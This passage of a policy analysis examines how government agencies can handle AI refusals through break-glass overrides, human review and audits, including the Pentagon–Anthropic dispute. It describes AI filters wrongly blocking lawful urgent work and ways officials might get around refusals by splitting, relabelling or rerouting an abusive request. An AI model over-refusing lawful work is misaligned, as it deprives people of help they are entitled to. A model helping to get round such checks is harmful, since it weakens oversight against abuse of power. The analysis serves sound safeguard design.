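| When someone checks the user | Before any emergency | Before and during the emergency |
| What the permission covers | A type of work | One task |
| How long it lasts | Until the vendor withdraws it | Hours |
| Delay in an emergency | Almost none | The time to get approval and lift the filter |
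| Best suited to | People who do sensitive work every week | People who need it once or twice a year |

Break-glass access keeps the filter on almost all the time. If an agency lifts the filter four times a year for 24 hours each time, it is off for 96 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 1.1%. An intruder who stole an account at a random moment would probably find the filter on, whereas a stolen vetted account would always have the wider access. This advantage shrinks if the intruder waits for an emergency or creates one.

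The two methods work well together. A vendor can verify an agency's scientists in advance and keep their wider access switched off until officials approve an override, so nobody has to prove their identity to the vendor during an outbreak. But a virologist who needs that access every week should have it without an override, because routine emergency approvals would soon become a formality.

### A public-health laboratory's rule

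Suppose a state laboratory uses a hosted model whose biology filter sometimes produces false alarms. The laboratory and the vendor agree in advance that two officials can have this one filter lifted for up to 24 hours.

The officials are the laboratory director and the health department's duty officer, who works in a different division. Each has a deputy with equal authority, and neither may approve their own request. The override covers two named scientists and a task described in writing, and leaves every other filter on. It may not be used to make a pathogen more dangerous, to produce a toxin, or to identify patients except for their care.

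Hospitals then report 14 people with a severe, unfamiliar illness. The laboratory has partly sequenced the virus and wants help comparing it with known viruses so doctors can choose a treatment. The hospitals need advice by 6 p.m.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 a.m. | The filter blocks the request |
| 10:20 a.m. | An approved backup model gives only general advice; specialists start work by hand but expect to need 30 hours |
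| 10:30 a.m. | A scientist requests an override, stating the task and the deadline |
| 10:50 a.m. | Both officials have approved in writing, and software notifies the state's inspector general |
| 11:40 a.m. | The vendor lifts the filter for the two scientists |
| 2:30 p.m. | The scientists check the results and advise the hospitals; the duty officer ends the override |
| Tuesday, 11:40 a.m. | The filter would have returned automatically by now |
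| The next Monday | Deadline for the inspector general's decision, made with advice from an outside virologist |

Lifting the filter took 100 minutes from the first refusal. This method would be too slow for an evacuation alert that can wait only ten minutes. It suits tasks that can wait a few hours but not the day or more that people would need to do them by hand. The laboratory should rehearse the procedure and use the measured time in its plan. After each override, it should send a test request to confirm that the filter is on again.

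Requiring two officials to approve an override makes a wrongful approval less likely but raises the risk that approval won't come in time. If each official is reachable 90% of the time, both are reachable only 81% of the time. If each has a deputy who is also reachable 90% of the time, each post is covered 99% of the time, and both are covered 98% of the time. These figures assume that absences are independent, but a storm or a public holiday could easily make several people unreachable at once.

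The benefit of requiring two officials to approve an override also depends on whether they judge independently. If each would wrongly approve 10% of improper requests and they judge independently, both will approve only 1% of those requests. If the second official simply follows the first half the time, the rate rises to 5.5%. Each official should therefore record a decision before seeing the other's.

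If the inspector general later finds the override improper, the laboratory must stop using the results unless stopping would endanger someone's life. Both officials lose their approval powers until a further inquiry, and the scientist is held responsible for any false statement in the request. An honest mistake should not end anyone's career, because officials who fear that outcome may refuse the next urgent request. The same two officials can't renew the 24 hours. If the outbreak continues, they must ask the inspector general for more time, and the laboratory should apply for vetted access.

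### What random audits miss

Reviewing every override is feasible if there are only a few a year. Once exceptions become routine, an agency has to check a sample. If reviewers check a share *s* of all uses at random, the probability that they check at least one of *m* misuses is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ.

If there are ten misuses, an audit that checks a random 5% of uses has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing all of them.

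| Share of uses checked | 1 misuse | 10 misuses | 30 misuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 26% | 26% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are the chance that a reviewer looks at a misuse, but the reviewer may not recognise it. If reviewers recognise only half of the misuses they see, the chance of catching at least one of the ten falls from 40% to about 22%. Someone who misuses the override only once has at most a 5% chance of being caught, which may not deter them.

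Checking even 5% can take a lot of work. Staff at Oslo University Hospital looked up patient records more than 100 million times a year, according to Riksrevisjonen. Checking 5% of those look-ups for two minutes each would take about 167,000 hours, a year's work for almost 100 people. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian simulation study, found that checking even a few percent of the access overrides at a large hospital would be a very large job. In practice the trusts checked far less. St. Olavs Hospital estimated that it made about ten log checks a year.

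The same arithmetic applies within a single override. If the two scientists send 400 requests in 24 hours and ten are improper, a reviewer who reads a random 20 will probably miss all ten. Reviewers should start with requests that don't match the stated task, come at odd hours or continue after the task is finished, then add a random sample. *Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018) took a similar approach to detecting possible misuse, analysing how staff at a large Dutch hospital used break-glass access.

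People affected by an override can also help find misuse. St. Olavs told the auditors that the snooping it had discovered came to light through specific suspicions and tips from patients. Norwegians can now check online who opened their health data, when and why, though an entry takes a week to appear, according to Helsenorge's *How health data about you is shared*. An agency could give residents similar notice when an override exposes their personal data. That wouldn't help in the laboratory example, where the outside virologist has to catch any misuse, because a question about a virus concerns no individual who might notice a problem and complain.

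### When the government itself is abusing its power

All of these checks depend on someone in authority wanting them to work. A government abusing its power may appoint both officials, decide what counts as an emergency and choose the reviewer. It could then use the override to get help that an AI system would otherwise refuse, along with paperwork that makes the abuse look lawful.

Agencies can make an override depend partly on someone outside the agency. In the laboratory's rule, the vendor has to lift the filter, and the inspector general learns of it immediately. Neither is fully independent. Governments can put pressure on vendors, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic, and a state inspector general may owe the job to the governor. US surveillance law also protects companies from lawsuits if they comply with an emergency request. AI vendors would probably want the same protection,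 but it would give them less reason to question a request. Outside involvement still makes abuse harder to hide, because more people have to know about each override. A court or a legislature's auditor would be a better reviewer where the law allows it.

Limiting which refusals an override can lift gives stronger protection. Lifting a biology filter doesn't help an official compile a list of protesters. An agency can allow break-glass access for subjects such as pathogens and malware, where filters mainly guard against outside attackers, and provide no override for tasks whose chief danger is abuse by the state, such as tracking people for their political activity. Some lawful requests would then have to go to people even in an emergency. The delay is a drawback, but it preserves the chance that one of those people will refuse.

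Supporters of an override can also point out that a government set on abuse has easier options, such as running an open-weight model on its own computers. Without an official procedure, honest staff might turn to unapproved tools that leave no record. This is a good argument for some legal route in an emergency. It is a weaker answer to the objection about abuse, because it implies that refusals offer little protection against such a government.

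These safeguards probably offer more protection against a county official than against a national government. A county official with a grudge may have only one AI system connected to the county's data, so requiring a second signature and notice to an outsider could stop the misuse. A national government has many systems and can change the rules. It can also extend an emergency power little by little, as Congress did when it lengthened the surveillance deadline. Writing the 24-hour limit into law and the vendor's contract would at least prevent an agency from extending it alone. A copy of every override record should also go to a body that the agency can't order to delete it, so that a later court or government can identify who approved each override.

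## Checking whether the arrangements still protect against abuse of power

An agency's plan for handling AI refusals still protects against abuse of power if a refused task can go ahead only when several people agree to it, including some whom the requester doesn't control. The agency can check this by tracing how a hypothetical abusive request would move through the fallbacks, reviews and overrides it built for urgent lawful work.

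### Why abuses of power have needed many people

Even dictators depend on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government, and those people can refuse (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025, *AI-enabled coups*). In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, collapsed within days.

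Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove the check that soldiers and officials provide, because a leader could replace them with systems loyal to one person. They think this could happen even in an established democracy. They are mainly concerned with future systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyberattack, so their argument applies much less to a model that summarises field reports.

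Suppose an abuse needs the help of 50 people, each of whom has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If AI does the work of 45 of them, the chance that at least one of the remaining five people refuses is only 23%. A single refusal may not stop the abuse, since the leader can find somebody else, but it causes delay and may alert others. The real chance could be far below 92%, because people tend to follow their colleagues. Large bureaucracies have carried out persecutions with very few refusals.

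A model that refuses can restore only part of this check, because 45 copies of one model have the same training and will mostly accept or refuse together, while 45 clerks would each decide separately.

A seizure of power needs many people's help, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help, as any of those people could. Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and they want it to refuse even if Anthropic makes the request. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone gained it by a fair process, whether courts, elections and the press can still check it, and whether its holder acts openly. A commenter on the forum post *Project Almira* asked who would enforce this rule if Anthropic's leaders or owners changed.

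*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit based on law instead of a company's values. AI agents would refuse to break the law even when the user orders it. The proposal concerns agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, according to LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that governments should verify that agents obey the law before giving them any official power.

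One advantage of a legal limit is that legislatures and courts set it, but it doesn't prevent abuses that the law permits or that a government legalizes first. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to support checks and balances whether or not the law requires them.

### The case for leaving the decision to the government

The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits partly because an elected government, unlike a vendor, answers to voters for its lawful decisions. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case over Claude. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, accepted that judges must be able to review national security claims, but argued that a company embedded in military systems should not keep a private veto over lawful operations.

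People who don't support the administration have raised the objection too. The historian Jill Lepore described Claude's constitution as transferring public responsibility from constitutional government to private firms, according to AI Productivity's *Historian Jill Lepore Dissects Anthropic's Claude Constitution*.

Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. However, Emil Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no other evidence that the company wanted a role in approving operations. If Michael's account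 is right, the arrangement would have worked badly in an emergency, because the call could easily have taken too long and a company employee would have decided a military question.

People can also die because a model wrongly refuses an order, and a model often has too little information to judge one. Even the two federal courts that reviewed the government's orders against Anthropic reached opposite results, though they applied different statutes. A model that has to decide within seconds whether an order is lawful will sometimes be wrong.

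These objections are most convincing when a refusal means the task never gets done. If the task instead goes to officials who can order staff to do it, the elected government still makes the final decision, and a named person is responsible for it. The government does lose time, so the length of the delay matters a great deal.

### What two courts decided about built-in limits

In August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court treated Anthropic's two limits as openly stated contract terms. Once Claude was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not access it, alter it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, the company would have had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic. *The Pentagon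 can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that her final order still leaves the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate designation by 2–1 in September under a 2018 procurement law that covers the risk of "any person" manipulating a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasoning of Judge Gregory Katsas, whom Judge Neomi Rao joined. Katsas accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motives were irrelevant. Anthropic argued that it had no remote off switch, but Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using an old version forever.

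Katsas also took seriously the possibility that military operations would fail because "overly constrained" models shut down unexpectedly, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that he had called the model unpredictable at the hearing in May. He did not require the department to examine each use of Claude separately, which might have shown where the limits mattered.

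Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she read "manipulate" as requiring subversion and deceit, which an honest and openly enforced restriction does not involve. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Defense Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's reasoning could cover trained refusals as well as contract terms, because either can stop a system from doing what the department wants. A vendor could therefore lose defence work because its model refuses to assist with abuses, even if the vendor is open about that limit. But the ruling allows the department to exclude such a vendor and does not require it to. Neither court ordered an agency to buy models without limits or to keep a model that refuses, so agencies can still decide which models to buy.

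The ruling may not be final. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had extended a law aimed at hostile foreigners to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court seems not to have decided on the request by early December.

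### Four questions for each arrangement

An agency can judge each part of its plan by how long an urgent lawful task waits, how many people must agree, what record remains, and who outside the chain of command learns of the task. The times below come from the earlier examples.

| Arrangement | Delay to an urgent lawful task | People who must agree, besides the requester | Record | Outsiders who learn of it |
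|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | Minutes to call in staff, then hours or days | Everyone who does the work | Ordinary files, often incomplete | Nobody, unless a worker reports it |
| Automatic failover | Seconds | Nobody | Software logs | Usually nobody |
| Human review | About 20 minutes if the reviewer isn't busy | One reviewer, or two for the gravest tasks | The request, the decision and the reasons | An independent lawyer, for the gravest tasks only |
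| Break-glass access | 100 minutes at the laboratory | Two officials and the vendor | The approvals and every request sent | The vendor and the inspector general, immediately |

Automatic failover is the fastest arrangement and the weakest on the other three questions, because a request succeeds as soon as the most permissive vendor's model accepts it.

Manual work protects people because it takes many staff, any of whom could refuse. Suppose officials want the home address and employer of each of the 5,000 people who attended a rally, and a clerk needs 40 minutes per person. The job would take about 3,300 hours, or 21 working days for 20 clerks. If each clerk has an independent 5% chance of refusing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A permissive model might finish the same evening, and only the requester would know.

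Clerks who do a task by hand after an AI system refuses it can object to it only if they understand what it is for. A clerk asked to look up 250 addresses may assume they are for a mailing. The instructions should therefore state the purpose of the work and that an AI system refused it. The agency should keep these instructions, because otherwise there may be no record of who ordered the work.

When people review an AI system's refusals, whom they answer to matters more than how many of them there are. Two deputies who owe their jobs to the same politician may be no more of a check than one. Most reviews also stay inside the agency, but the agency could send an outside auditor a monthly count of the refusals that reviewers reversed, sorted by type of task, without slowing any decision.

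Break-glass access leaves the best record and informs outsiders soonest, but it is too slow for many emergencies. The outside reviewer can also miss a single improper request among hundreds of proper ones.

A determined official will look for the easiest way around a refusal. Requiring two signatures for an override adds no protection if the system can automatically send the same request to a permissive model. The plan should specify which ways around a refusal are open for each type of task.

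### Three requests through the whole design

This exercise uses the imaginary state agency and laboratory because, apart from the CDC's refusals in 2025, there seems to be no public record of an agency sending requests like the three below through a model and its fallbacks. It assumes the model declines each request, except where the table gives another possibility.

| Stage | Toxic-release warning | Analysis of an outbreak sample | List of opposition organisers to detain |
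|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Declines to translate the chemical details | A filter blocks the request | Declines, or does the task |
| Another model | Skipped | Gives only general advice | Closed |
| Simpler tool | A translated template | None | None |
| Human review | Skipped | Two officials approve an override | The agency head and an independent lawyer must both agree |
| Break-glass access | Too slow | The vendor lifts the filter after 100 minutes | Closed |
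| Manual work | An interpreter covers any language without a template | Starts early but needs 30 hours | Starts only if both approve |
| Result | Proceeds within 10 minutes | Slows by 100 minutes but meets its deadline | Stops unless both approve or the first model complied |

For the toxic-release warning, the officer sends the English alert immediately. When a completeness check shows that the translations are missing, the officer adds the street names to the templates and a colleague checks them. All of this can fit within the ten-minute limit because nobody has to ask permission.

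An official could also abuse this fast route, for example by announcing a false chemical leak to clear a square before a demonstration. The template would work as well for a false warning as for a real one. Publicity provides the protection here, because thousands of people receive the warning within minutes and reporters can ask the fire service whether there was a leak. A route with very few approvals is therefore safer for a public message than for a secret task.

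The laboratory's override lets the analysis of the outbreak sample go ahead well before the 6 p.m. deadline. In the closest real case, the CDC needed a change to its ordinary access, not an emergency override.

While the filter is off, one of the two approved scientists could ask how to make the virus spread more easily. If the model answered, a later review might expose the violation, but the scientist would still have the information. The laboratory accepts this risk from two vetted people for at most 24 hours to get treatment advice the same day.

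The agency should test the detention-list request alongside a similar lawful one. Suppose detectives have court warrants for six people accused of arson at a rally and ask for their current addresses. A cautious model might refuse both. For the lawful one, a reviewer can phone the court, confirm the six warrants and have a clerk look up the addresses, perhaps within half an hour. The abusive request has no warrant and selects people for their political role. No other model receives it, no override covers it, and the refusal stands if either the agency head or the lawyer says no.

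An official who wants the list can still try to get around the plan:

- The first model may simply comply, as ChatGPT did with DOGE's questions about humanities grants. Every measure in the plan starts with a refusal, so none of them would begin.
- The official may split the task. One request asks for the names on rally permits, another matches names to addresses, and a third ranks people by their online following. Each can look like routine work.
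- The official may relabel it, for example as a safety check for a public event.
- The official may run an open-weight model on another computer, outside the plan altogether.

Controls on the data cover most of these gaps. The agency can require a second person to approve any bulk search that links political activity to home addresses, and it can log each search, whichever software the official uses. These controls also work if the official gives the job to a clerk with a spreadsheet.

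Testers should also send the split and relabelled versions. They should use invented names and have a controller ready to stop any request that gets through. If the plan stops all of 60 varied requests, the failure rate for similar requests could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three. The agency head and the lawyer should receive some of these requests without warning. If both approve the list, the clerks who would compile it are the only people left inside the agency who can refuse.

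### Whether fallbacks make refusal pointless or affordable

Arguably, a good fallback makes refusal pointless, because officials get the work done anyway. But a government whose fallback limits the delay to a few minutes may also have less reason to demand a model that never refuses.

Adding a fallback to the earlier comparison of the two errors shows when each claim would be right. Here *p* is the probability that a refused request is abusive, and *A* is still the harm an abuse does. Let *b* be the share of abusive requests that the fallback completes, and *d* the harm that remains from delaying a lawful request. The refusal does more good than harm if

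*p* × *A* × (1 − *b*) > (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Refusal achieves almost nothing if *b* is close to 1 and does little harm if *d* is close to 0. The next table gives the left side minus the right side for invented values. An abuse and the complete failure of a lawful task each cause 100 units of harm. Automatically switching to a permissive model reduces the harm from delay to 1 unit but lets 80% of abusive requests succeed. Human review reduces the harm from delay to 5 units and lets 2% of abusive requests succeed.

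| Share of refused requests that are abusive | No fallback | Automatic switching | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −98 | −0.8 | −4.0 |
| 10% | −80 | +1.1 | +5.3 |
| 50% | 0 | +9.5 | +46.5 |

With no fallback, refusal does much more harm than good unless abuse is very common. Automatic switching and human review both remove most of that harm, but automatic switching also removes most of the protection against abuse. Human review does better than automatic switching once more than about 5% of refused requests are abusive, which supports switching automatically only for known false alarms. This advantage depends on reviewers being willing to reject requests. When 10% of refused requests are abusive, the gain from human review would fall from 5.3 to 0.5 if reviewers approved half of the abusive ones.

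There is little real evidence for either claim. The Pentagon's experience gives some support to the claim that refusal is pointless. When Anthropic kept its two limits, the department turned to other vendors. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already told the company that he had many others to choose from. According to Freedom Bunker, Michael complained on CNBC in November 2026 that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Other companies' models may now do that work, though he did not say so. There seems to be no public evidence that Anthropic's limits prevented or delayed any mass surveillance or autonomous attack.

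The limits led to a public dispute, which quiet compliance would not have done. As a result, judges examined the department's demands, and Anthropic's emails with Michael became part of a court record. OpenAI also announced that its own agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance, so the replacement may have kept some of the protection.

Some of the government's earlier behaviour fits the claim that fallbacks make refusals easier to accept. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while the two limits were in force, and the California court found that the department did not treat the limits as a security risk at the time. Michael became alarmed when he realised that the military had no alternative to Claude, which suggests that the lack of a fallback made the limits harder to accept. GSA also dropped its proposed ban on refusals, although contractors' objections are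 at least as likely a reason.

Later events count against this claim. The Pentagon still did not accept Claude's limits once it had substitutes, and Michael still called Anthropic a supply chain risk in November. Hegseth objected in principle to a vendor holding a veto, and having a faster fallback would not resolve that objection. But Judge Lin found that the government had wanted to punish Anthropic for its public criticism, so the Pentagon's refusal to return is weak evidence of how much the limits themselves hindered it.

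Another possible explanation is that the government puts up with a vendor's limits when it can't get the same ability elsewhere. Even after the ban, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding software weaknesses, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. If that is right, a second vendor with fewer limits could make an agency less tolerant of refusals, because it could easily drop the stricter vendor. Trained staff don't make dropping the vendor as easy, since they are usually too slow to replace the model permanently.

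Researchers could test this by comparing agencies that have rehearsed manual fallbacks with agencies that rely on a second vendor, and recording which later ask for filters to be removed. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.
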